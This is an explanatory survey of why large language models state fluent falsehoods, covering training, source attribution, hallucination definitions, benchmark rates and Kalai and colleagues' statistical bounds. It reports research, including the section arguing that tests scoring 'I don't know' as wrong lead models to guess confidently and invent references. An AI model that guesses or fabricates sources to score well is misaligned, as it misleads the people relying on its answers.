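# Factual grounding in large language models: why fluent text contradicts known facts, and how tools and outside sources help

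## What a language model stores and what grounding means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models learn from very large collections of writing. Much of their output is correct, but some is false, and the false sentences are as fluent as the true ones, so a reader usually cannot tell them apart by the wording.

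In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three popular models on 9 May 2025 for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2002). DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. Each answer still has the right form, with a university, a date and a title that a machine learning student might well have chosen.

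Some models do better on questions like this. The researcher Martin Monperrus asked 29 models about Monperrus's own life, in tests that ran into early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 produced no false statements and GPT-5.1 produced two. One Qwen model replied that no widely recognised person has that name, which is accurate but gives no biographical information.

### From text to weights

Models handle text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a common word or part of a rarer one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

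P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". The model generates a dissertation title by the same procedure as a greeting. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the probabilities to a body of text, not to the procedure itself. They point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that one can rewrite any probability distribution over whole texts as a series of next-token probabilities.

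The model computes its probabilities with its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to multiply and combine the input. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets most of their values. In this stage, the model predicts each next token in real text, and the training software shifts every weight slightly to make the actual token more probable. Fine-tuning then continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions, to change how the model behaves.

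Few companies publish what went into these stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data of the institute's model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Pretraining used about 4,575 billion tokens from 3.1 billion documents. An intermediate stage added 34 billion tokens, and the final stage, which turns the model into an assistant, added only 1.6 billion, or roughly one token in every 2,900. Nearly all the text from which this model could have learned a fact is therefore pretraining text. There are more than 140 tokens of training text for each of the model's 32 billion weights, so the weights cannot store all of it word for word. They store whatever regularities helped with prediction, including many facts.

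What a model can state from its weights alone is usually called parametric knowledge, and it behaves differently from a database. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A database would have returned nothing if it had no entry, or the same wrong date each time if the entry was wrong. The model's weights assigned probabilities to plausible dates, and the software picked from those dates each time.

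The other way a fact can reach an answer is through the context window, which is the text a model can take in at once while it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents that come with it. Text in the window affects the answer without changing the weights. The window can be very large. *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), a review of that Google model by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives its size as 1 million tokens. Web search also works through the window. In the search test that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the model writes a query, and a program sends it to a search engine and appends the results to the context.

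### The missing record of sources

A model that gives a fact from its weights has, as a rule, no record of the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trace this to the way pretraining works. Its goal is to find the weights θ that maximise

Σ log P(x; θ)

where the sum runs over all documents x in the collection. Each x is just the document's tokens. A web address or a publisher's name has an effect only if it happens to stand in the text, and the adjustments from billions of documents all go into the same set of numbers. A model can often name the author of a famous line, but that is because the line and the name occur together in many places. The pairing is one more learned regularity, with no file behind it.

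When a user asks such a model for a reference without giving it search, the model generates one the same way it generates any other text. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier measurements in which 86% and up to 91.4% of such references were invented. Of the genuine ones, 24–46% were attached to the wrong claim. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates can't be used to judge current models. The paper's own tests are more informative, because GPT-4.1 answered many more questions correctly than the small models Huang and colleagues had trained to cite, but still cited less reliably.

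A model can learn to link a fact to its source, but this takes extra steps that standard pretraining leaves out. Khalifa and colleagues wrote 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, gave each an identifier made from fragments of surnames, and trained a model on the text and identifiers together. They then asked about documents that they had left out of fine-tuning. Putting one identifier at the end of each document was not enough for the model to name the right source. Showing the model each document several times, with the sentences in a different order, also mattered. Huang and colleagues used material from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, with document titles as identifiers. They generated extra questions and answers that went both from source to fact and from fact to source. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over simply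 adding the title at the end, in models of 3 and 7 billion weights. Their software also let the model cite only titles that exist in the collection, which prevents it from citing invented documents but not from citing the wrong ones.

OLMoTrace looks for an answer's sources outside the model, in a search index of all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. The index takes up 40 terabytes of disk, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds to find stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training documents. Its developers caution that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer and isn't a citation supporting it. The method also requires the full training data, which most companies don't release.

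Even when a document is in the context window, it can be unclear whether a fact in the model's output came from the document or from the weights. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when the two agree, the model produces the same sentence whichever source it used, so nobody can tell from the output which it was. The paper explores running the model with and without the document and comparing its internal states. It presents the result as a diagnostic signal that falls well short of a verifier.

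### Factual and grounded

A statement is factual if it is true, and grounded if an identifiable source supports it. The source may itself be wrong, so a statement can be grounded without being factual, or factual without being grounded. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of how closely models keep to a text when they summarise it, gives the example of a passage containing the claim that "water has a smell". A model that repeats the claim is grounded in the passage but wrong about water, while one that writes "water is odorless" is right about water but contradicts the passage.

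| Case | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| True and sourced | The Space Needle went up for the 1962 World's Fair | A web page with that statement, which the reader can open |
| True and unsourced | Water is odourless | None: the supplied passage has the opposite |
| False and sourced | Water has a smell | The supplied passage |
| False and unsourced | Adam Kalai's dissertation is "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | None |

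Here, "unsourced" means unsupported by a particular source. Any chemistry textbook would support the sentence about odourless water, which counts as unsourced only because the task was to summarise that one passage. The Space Needle sentence comes from an answer by OLMo, and OLMoTrace found the wording in OLMo's training data. This match gives the reader a source to check, but it doesn't prove the sentence is true, because a phrase can mislead out of context and some websites are unreliable.

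### Two senses of "hallucination"

Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations, but they also use the word for output that departs from a supplied text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word's meaning changed. In machine translation, it first meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything the input document did not support, even if it was true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover factual errors in general. Recent surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguish faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the supplied text, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world.

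An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the context contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the user asks where Holmes lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination by the first standard but correct by the second.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* proposes making the standard explicit. An evaluator first fixes a reference world W, which is what counts as true, and a policy P for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim c in the answer to an input x then gets a value T(x, c) of true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false. For a summary of an earnings report, W is the report and no other source may override it, so "exceeded analyst expectations" is false if the report says the company missed them. For the question of who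 won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, W is the official record, and "Haruki Murakami" is false because Jon Fosse won. Some disagreement remains over claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. This definition marks them unknown and does not count them as hallucinations, whereas Bao and colleagues do count them if they are also untrue of the world.

Published rates are where the confusion does most damage. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, reported 13.6% for the same model. Both figures can be right, because the tests have almost nothing in common. The 88% comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. It has 6,000 hard factual questions, which the model must answer closed-book, without documents or search,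 and with the instruction to decline if it is unsure. The rate is

i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the partly correct ones and a the questions that the model declined. Correct answers do not appear in it at all. It measures how often the model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer, and it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a rate of 81%, which works out to wrong answers on about 49% of all questions.

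Vectara gives a language model an article and tells it to write a summary using only the information in it. A detector model then scores each summary. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below a threshold, excluding articles the language model declined to summarise. A summary should pass if it faithfully repeats an error in the article, but fail if it adds a true fact from the model's memory.

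A model can get a low closed-book hallucination rate by declining often, however little it has stored. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and the very small LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right.

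Memory and faithfulness are also separate abilities. Cheng and colleagues tested the same models on closed-book questions and on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the closed-book questions and 36.2% on the document-based answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. Because the two tests rank these models in opposite order, a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret unless its author names the test.

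### The route from memory to citation

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from 2022, learned to send queries to outside tools before answering, and most large chatbots can now search the web. With search, answering the dissertation question takes five steps. First, the weights supply a plausible title. Second, the model or the software around it has to start a search instead of answering with that title. Third, the search has to return a page about the right Kalai that lists the right thesis. Fourth, the model has to use the title from that page, even if its weights make another title more likely. Fifth, the link beside the answer has to lead to a page that contains the title, because a reader who doesn't click will take the link as proof.

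## Why a model writes confident news prose without a source

A language model can write plausible news from its weights alone, with no source to support it. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" (2022) notes that a large model, given the first sentences of a news article, continues in "a brisk journalistic style". Its statements are confident, but they imitate what news articles usually contain and aren't tied to any reference work. LaMDA's developers therefore taught it to look claims up.

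In this invented example, a news story opens, "A fire tore through a furniture warehouse in Port Ellery early Tuesday, forcing about 40 people from nearby homes." A model might continue, "Fire Chief Daniel Marsh said crews needed three hours to control the blaze. 'We're lucky nobody was inside,' Marsh said. Officials put the damage at $2.3 million and said the cause was under investigation."

Reports of fires usually quote an official early on, so "Fire" is a likely first word and "Chief" is likely after it. The form of the story makes a first name likely next, but nothing in the opening sentence favours Daniel over Maria or Kevin. The model spreads its probability over many common names, and the software picks one. After the surname, "said" is easy to predict. So is the second "Marsh", because the name is now in the context window. The finished story is consistent with itself, although nobody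 has checked any of it.

| Words | What the form of a news story fixes | What only the facts could fix |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire Chief Daniel Marsh said" | A title, a full name and "said" | Who runs the fire service in Port Ellery |
| "three hours" | A length of time that suits a large fire | When the crews arrived and finished |
| "We're lucky nobody was inside" | A short quotation expressing relief | Whether the building was empty, and what the chief said |
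| "$2.3 million" | A sum that suits a warehouse | The actual estimate, if there is one |
| "the cause was under investigation" | A stock closing phrase | Whether investigators already had an answer |

Suppose the model gave "Daniel" a probability of 2% and "said" a probability of 90%. Both words look the same on the page, so the reader can't see that the name had a low probability. The confident tone comes from the training data. Reporters sound sure of the fire chief's name because they have usually phoned the fire station to check it, but a model can learn their tone from the articles without checking anything.

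### Early tests of generated news

Researchers began measuring how convincing such prose is before LaMDA appeared. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model that writes an article to fit a headline, a date and the name of an outlet. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from the web, with each part of an article marked as a separate field, so that it learned the joint probability

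p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

where the domain is the outlet's web address. A user could fill in some fields and let Grover generate the others.

The researchers then paid raters to score 400 articles from 1 to 3, with three raters per article. Human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 for trustworthiness, while Grover's versions, written from the same headlines and outlets, averaged 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real news. Raters judged whether each article "reads like" something from a trustworthy source, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that this emphasises style. Grover could therefore raise the score without supporting its claims any better.

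*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a more direct test of whether people can tell generated news from real news. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Each model also got three earlier news articles as examples. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read either the real article or the generated one under each headline. They rated it on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

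Excluding "I don't know" answers, people were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad control model and 76% about the smallest GPT-3. Accuracy fell to 52% for the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, compared with 50% for guessing. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%.

The article that fooled people most, with only 12% of judgements correct, was about the United Methodist Church's plan to split over gay marriage. According to the article, a split in 1968 had created the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that year to form the United Methodist Church. The GPT-3 researchers had suggested that factual errors might help readers recognize generated articles, since the model has no access to the events behind a headline. This error evidently didn't help much. A false historical detail reads like a true one,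 so a reader has to know the history or look it up to catch the mistake.

People have not become much better at telling AI text from human text since. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, gives an accuracy of only about 55%, even for people who get special instructions and examples. Language models are now better at it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest ones can tell human from AI authorship from a single text. But knowing whether a person or a model wrote an article doesn't establish whether the fire chief in it exists.

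### Errors that many people have written down

Models learn false content from their training data as well as form. Lin, Hilton and Evans (*TruthfulQA*, 2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, which roughly means that many people have written something like it. They contrast such falsehoods with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that learned its training data better should get the multiplication right. But GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, and learning the same web pages better could make that answer more likely.

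TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437, and they added 380 more without trying them first. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human score of 94% came from one person who answered 250 of the questions and could look things up online, which the model couldn't do.

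Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers had picked many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the result could have come from some other weakness of large models, such as trouble with odd phrasing. To check, they tried questions with the same sentence structure but no popular misconception behind them, and the larger models did better on those. This makes imitation the more likely explanation.

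The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's developers, reports that scores now seem to rise with size, even in base models, which have had only pretraining. It judges the strongest of the newer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be probably close to human level. Chat models still scored well above base models of similar general ability, so later training seems to remove a good part of the falsehoods learned in pretraining.

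It is hard to tell from the scores how much remains. *Gaming TruthfulQA* describes a simple decision tree that could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the question. The developers introduced a version with only two choices, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that its wording also reveals answers. Their classifier never sees the question and uses six surface features, including length, hedging and negation. The paper's project page reports 68.9% accuracy, higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026. For example, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. A model that merely prefers cautious wording would score well. Removing the worst pairs leaves the ranking of models largely unchanged, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any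 single score.

The same difference in style can cause a checker to err in the opposite direction. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applied an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, to TruthfulQA's answers. The model tended to favor the false answers, which are shorter and more assertive.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on how models work internally. They gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". When they put the same question in an assistant chat format, the model's reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

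The researchers traced the difference to features, which are patterns of activity in the network that they could link to a recognisable theme. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates other features, for familiar people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers boosted these known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened them in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

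This mechanism can fail when a name is only partly familiar. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not co-author. Several familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. These features can be active even when the model can't recall what the researcher published. Instead of refusing, the model gave a plausible title, much as it supplies a chief in the fire story. Strongly suppressing the familiar-name features eventually made the model decline to answer.

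Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the internal state for directions that were active almost only on one group. One direction responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", and another to "Michael Jordan". To see whether such a direction affects the answer, they added some of it to the model's internal state:

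x_new = x + αd

Here x is the state at a given token, d is the direction and α is the amount added. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all the test questions about unknown items. Removing the direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues found these directions using the base model, but the directions also worked in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning reuses a signal that pretraining had already produced.

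This account is incomplete. Anthropic's researchers had to use interventions much stronger than the model's normal activity, and turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Detecting an unknown name doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a model with an internal signal that perfectly separates real names from invented ones. Asked about the capital of "Norlandia", an invented country, the model still begins by repeating the name, and the signal makes the words of a refusal less likely.

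### Associations that override the prompt

A model can also make mistakes when it has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues proposed that an association common in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the prompt. In one of their examples, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the user needs to bring the car.

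They model this as a contest between two paths, each made of a cue k in the prompt and a task t that the cue brings up:

P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

The prompt is z, the shortcut answer yₛ and the correct answer y*. The first ratio on the right compares how frequent the two paths are in the training text, and the second compares how strongly each path leads to its own answer. If the shortcut is frequent enough, its answer becomes the more likely one. However, the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two cues, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues also accept that a model can avoid the shortcut if it has learned from texts where both cues occur together, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

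Their main test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names, a description that fits both people and one fact that rules one of them out. The models could not use search. Error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in between. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its low rate may understate its errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no error rate exceeded 3.38%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

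Missing knowledge explains only part of these errors. The researchers also asked about the two deciding facts separately. With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. More reasoning cut its overall error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%, but slightly raised Gemini's.

A second set of 500 everyday problems, like the car wash problem, tests the claim about the prompt more directly, because the deciding condition is in the question and the model doesn't have to recall an obscure fact. Error rates on this set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

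We don't yet know whether frequency is the cause. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data to count associations, and a simple preference for famous names doesn't fit their results. Every model made fewer errors on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They suggest that the errors come from a link between a person and a particular award, institution or field. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from the models' answers, not their internal workings.

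### Imitation after assistant training

GPT-3 in 2020 continued whatever text it received. Today's assistants have had further training, which for some, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, included examples of declining to answer. When asked a simple question about an unknown person, such as what sport they play, an assistant now apologises instead of guessing "Pickleball", as a model that only imitated web text would. The same weights can still produce the guess, and they do when the chat format is missing or when the name is just familiar enough.

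A model can apparently notice a problem with a request and still make up an answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 assistant models for code that was impossible to write or depended on things that don't exist. The two oldest models hedged in only 4% of the answers they made up, while the three models that made up answers least often hedged in 29% of theirs. The paper interprets this as a sign that models first learn to notice a suspect request and only later learn to refuse it. The pattern across all 17 models is suggestive at best (rank correlation of −0.46, p = 0.06).

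None of these experiments involved a request for a news story, which is probably harder than a question about one name. If a user asks who the fire chief of Port Ellery is, the default refusal can apply. But if the user asks for 200 words of news about the fire, the model has to write a story, and a news story usually includes an official, a figure and a quotation. Even the usual phrase for missing information, "officials have not released the cause", is a claim about what officials did. An assistant could leave blanks or warn the user that it made up the details, but the articles it learned from don't do that. Imitation explains well which details a model makes up, but it explains less well why a model that can decline makes them up at all. That also depends on a statistical lower bound on errors and on tests that reward guessing.

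## Why rare facts come out wrong and why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why a model that can decline to answer still makes things up. First, fitting a model to text makes it produce some false statements even if the text contains none. Second, later training fails to remove these errors because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing. The first claim is a theorem, while the second is an argument about incentives with thinner evidence. The four researchers, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, posted the argument in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

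### Generating a text and judging one

Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does well at pretraining, which means matching the probabilities of text in general, will make certain errors even if it is trained only on true sentences. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, and neither would one that copied out a random document from that training data, but both would be bad at matching those probabilities. They show this by comparing generation with a task that is in some sense easier, judging whether a finished text is valid.

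The analysis divides a set of plausible texts into valid texts V and errors E. Training text comes from a probability distribution p that contains no errors. The trained model is a second distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

The judging task is "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked evenly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. One computes the probability that the model gives to a text and labels the text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this judge gets wrong is err_iiv. Corollary 1 of the preprint, which became Theorem 1 in *Nature*, links the two rates:

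err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is tiny wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. If A is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

This is the difference between how often the model generates a text from A and how often such a text appears in the training distribution.

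The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts an error only when the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge rejects valid texts when the model gives them low probability, even though they occur in the training distribution. If δ is small, the model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in that distribution. The valid texts among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so the rest of the probability must fall on errors.

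For a single birthday, this bound is very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose the date isn't in the training data, the model must name a date, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

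Now suppose that the model always replies "I don't know", although the training text always gives a date. The model makes no errors. That reply is the only text above the threshold, and it has probability 1 in the model and 0 in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it never saw, but only by departing from the statistics of its training text.

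### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A small δ is a much weaker condition, because it involves only one threshold rather than every level of confidence. Even a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0.

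Pretraining minimises the loss L, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Imagine multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by some number s, then shrinking or stretching everything so that the total is 1 again. Kalai and colleagues show that

δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1

δ is the slope of the loss as s begins to change. If the model generates texts from A 30% of the time but they make up only 20% of the training distribution, δ is 0.1, and slightly reducing their probabilities would lower the loss. A model trained to a minimum of the loss has already made this adjustment, provided it is flexible enough to do so.

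An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), gives an example of how a model can predict text well and still generate false statements. Someone typing about lunch will often follow "tuna" with "sandwich" or "salad", so a phone keyboard should suggest both. But if a model generates whole sentences about who ate what, where and on which day, nearly all of them will be false, even though its probabilities for such sentences are right.

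OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that adjusts the weights to make highly scored answers more likely. These measurements concern the choice between A, B, C and D, so they are only indirect evidence about δ. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee truthful output. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

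### Facts that appear once

Turning the general bound into a number requires knowing how often the judge fails. For arbitrary facts, the preprint's Theorem 2 uses Alan Turing's idea that things seen only once indicate how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird is of a species not yet in the log is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

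Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions. Each question c has one correct answer, chosen evenly at random from a set of possible ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples. The singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method then produces a model for which

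err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays this is 364. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, there are 100 million examples and calibration is perfect, the terms are:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20% |
| 2/364 | 0.55% |
| (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/√100,000,000 | 1.46% |
| δ | 0 |
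| Lower bound on the error rate | about 18.0% |

The theorem also gives an upper bound. A simple method that memorises every answer in the data and picks a date uniformly at random for everyone else is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate in this example is at most about 20.1%. The data therefore do not force an error rate much above the singleton rate. The correction for N matters in small samples. With 1 million examples the lower bound falls to about 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is below zero.

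The usual summary of the theorem is that the share of birthdays a model gets wrong will be at least as large as the share that appear once in its training data. The second share, the singleton rate, counts training examples rather than people. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two obscure people, the rate is 20%, although two of the three people are singletons. The errors also needn't fall on the singletons. The memorising method gets those right and errs on people whose birthdays are missing from the data. Real models may well fail on facts that appear once in their training data too, but that doesn't follow from this theorem.

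The proof depends on the answers being arbitrary. Training can't depend on the answer to a question that never appeared, so that answer can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training ended. The judge is then wrong half the time on average on unseen questions, however it classifies the possible answers. Its error from these questions is therefore half their probability, and doubling that gives the full probability. Kalai and colleagues contrast a pet's birthday, which no pattern can predict, with spelling and matching brackets, where larger models stop making errors. Many real facts lie between these. A surname is a clue to a person's nationality, so a model can guess nationalities it never saw better than chance, and the bound would be too high for them.

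The other assumptions are that the training data contains no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, but expect error rates to be higher without it. They have not measured the singleton rate of any real training collection, so 20% is only an illustration. In the *Nature* version, they write that a 2026 experimental study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns "largely corroborates" the predicted link between errors, singletons and calibration.

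The theorem explains invented references less well. Publications usually appear in many places, such as indexes, personal web pages and the reference lists of other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical need for models to invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. The wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may be an example of this.

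Kalai and colleagues' simplest example of a poor model is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and will be wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on. Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

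### Whether errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, before any further training. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program isn't calibrated to ordinary text, and further training can also move a language model away from calibration.

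Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable model can avoid errors. Their main proof uses diagonalisation, a method from set theory. They list every possible model as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to each sᵢ to differ from the output of hᵢ, so every model is wrong about at least one input. A second theorem extends this to infinitely many inputs per model, but its printed construction doesn't achieve that. It chooses the model for input k by the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it uses each model only once. Choosing each model infinitely often would fix this.

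These proofs don't settle the disagreement. Because they construct the truth to make the listed models fail, they don't show how often a model would be wrong about birthdays or fire chiefs. They also count every output that differs from the truth as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues nearly concede that refusing differs from hallucinating when they discuss whether a given computer program will ever stop running, a question that no algorithm can answer in every case. They write that a model will hallucinate if it answers all such questions and be incomplete if it refuses them, though Kalai and his co-authors would accept the refusal.

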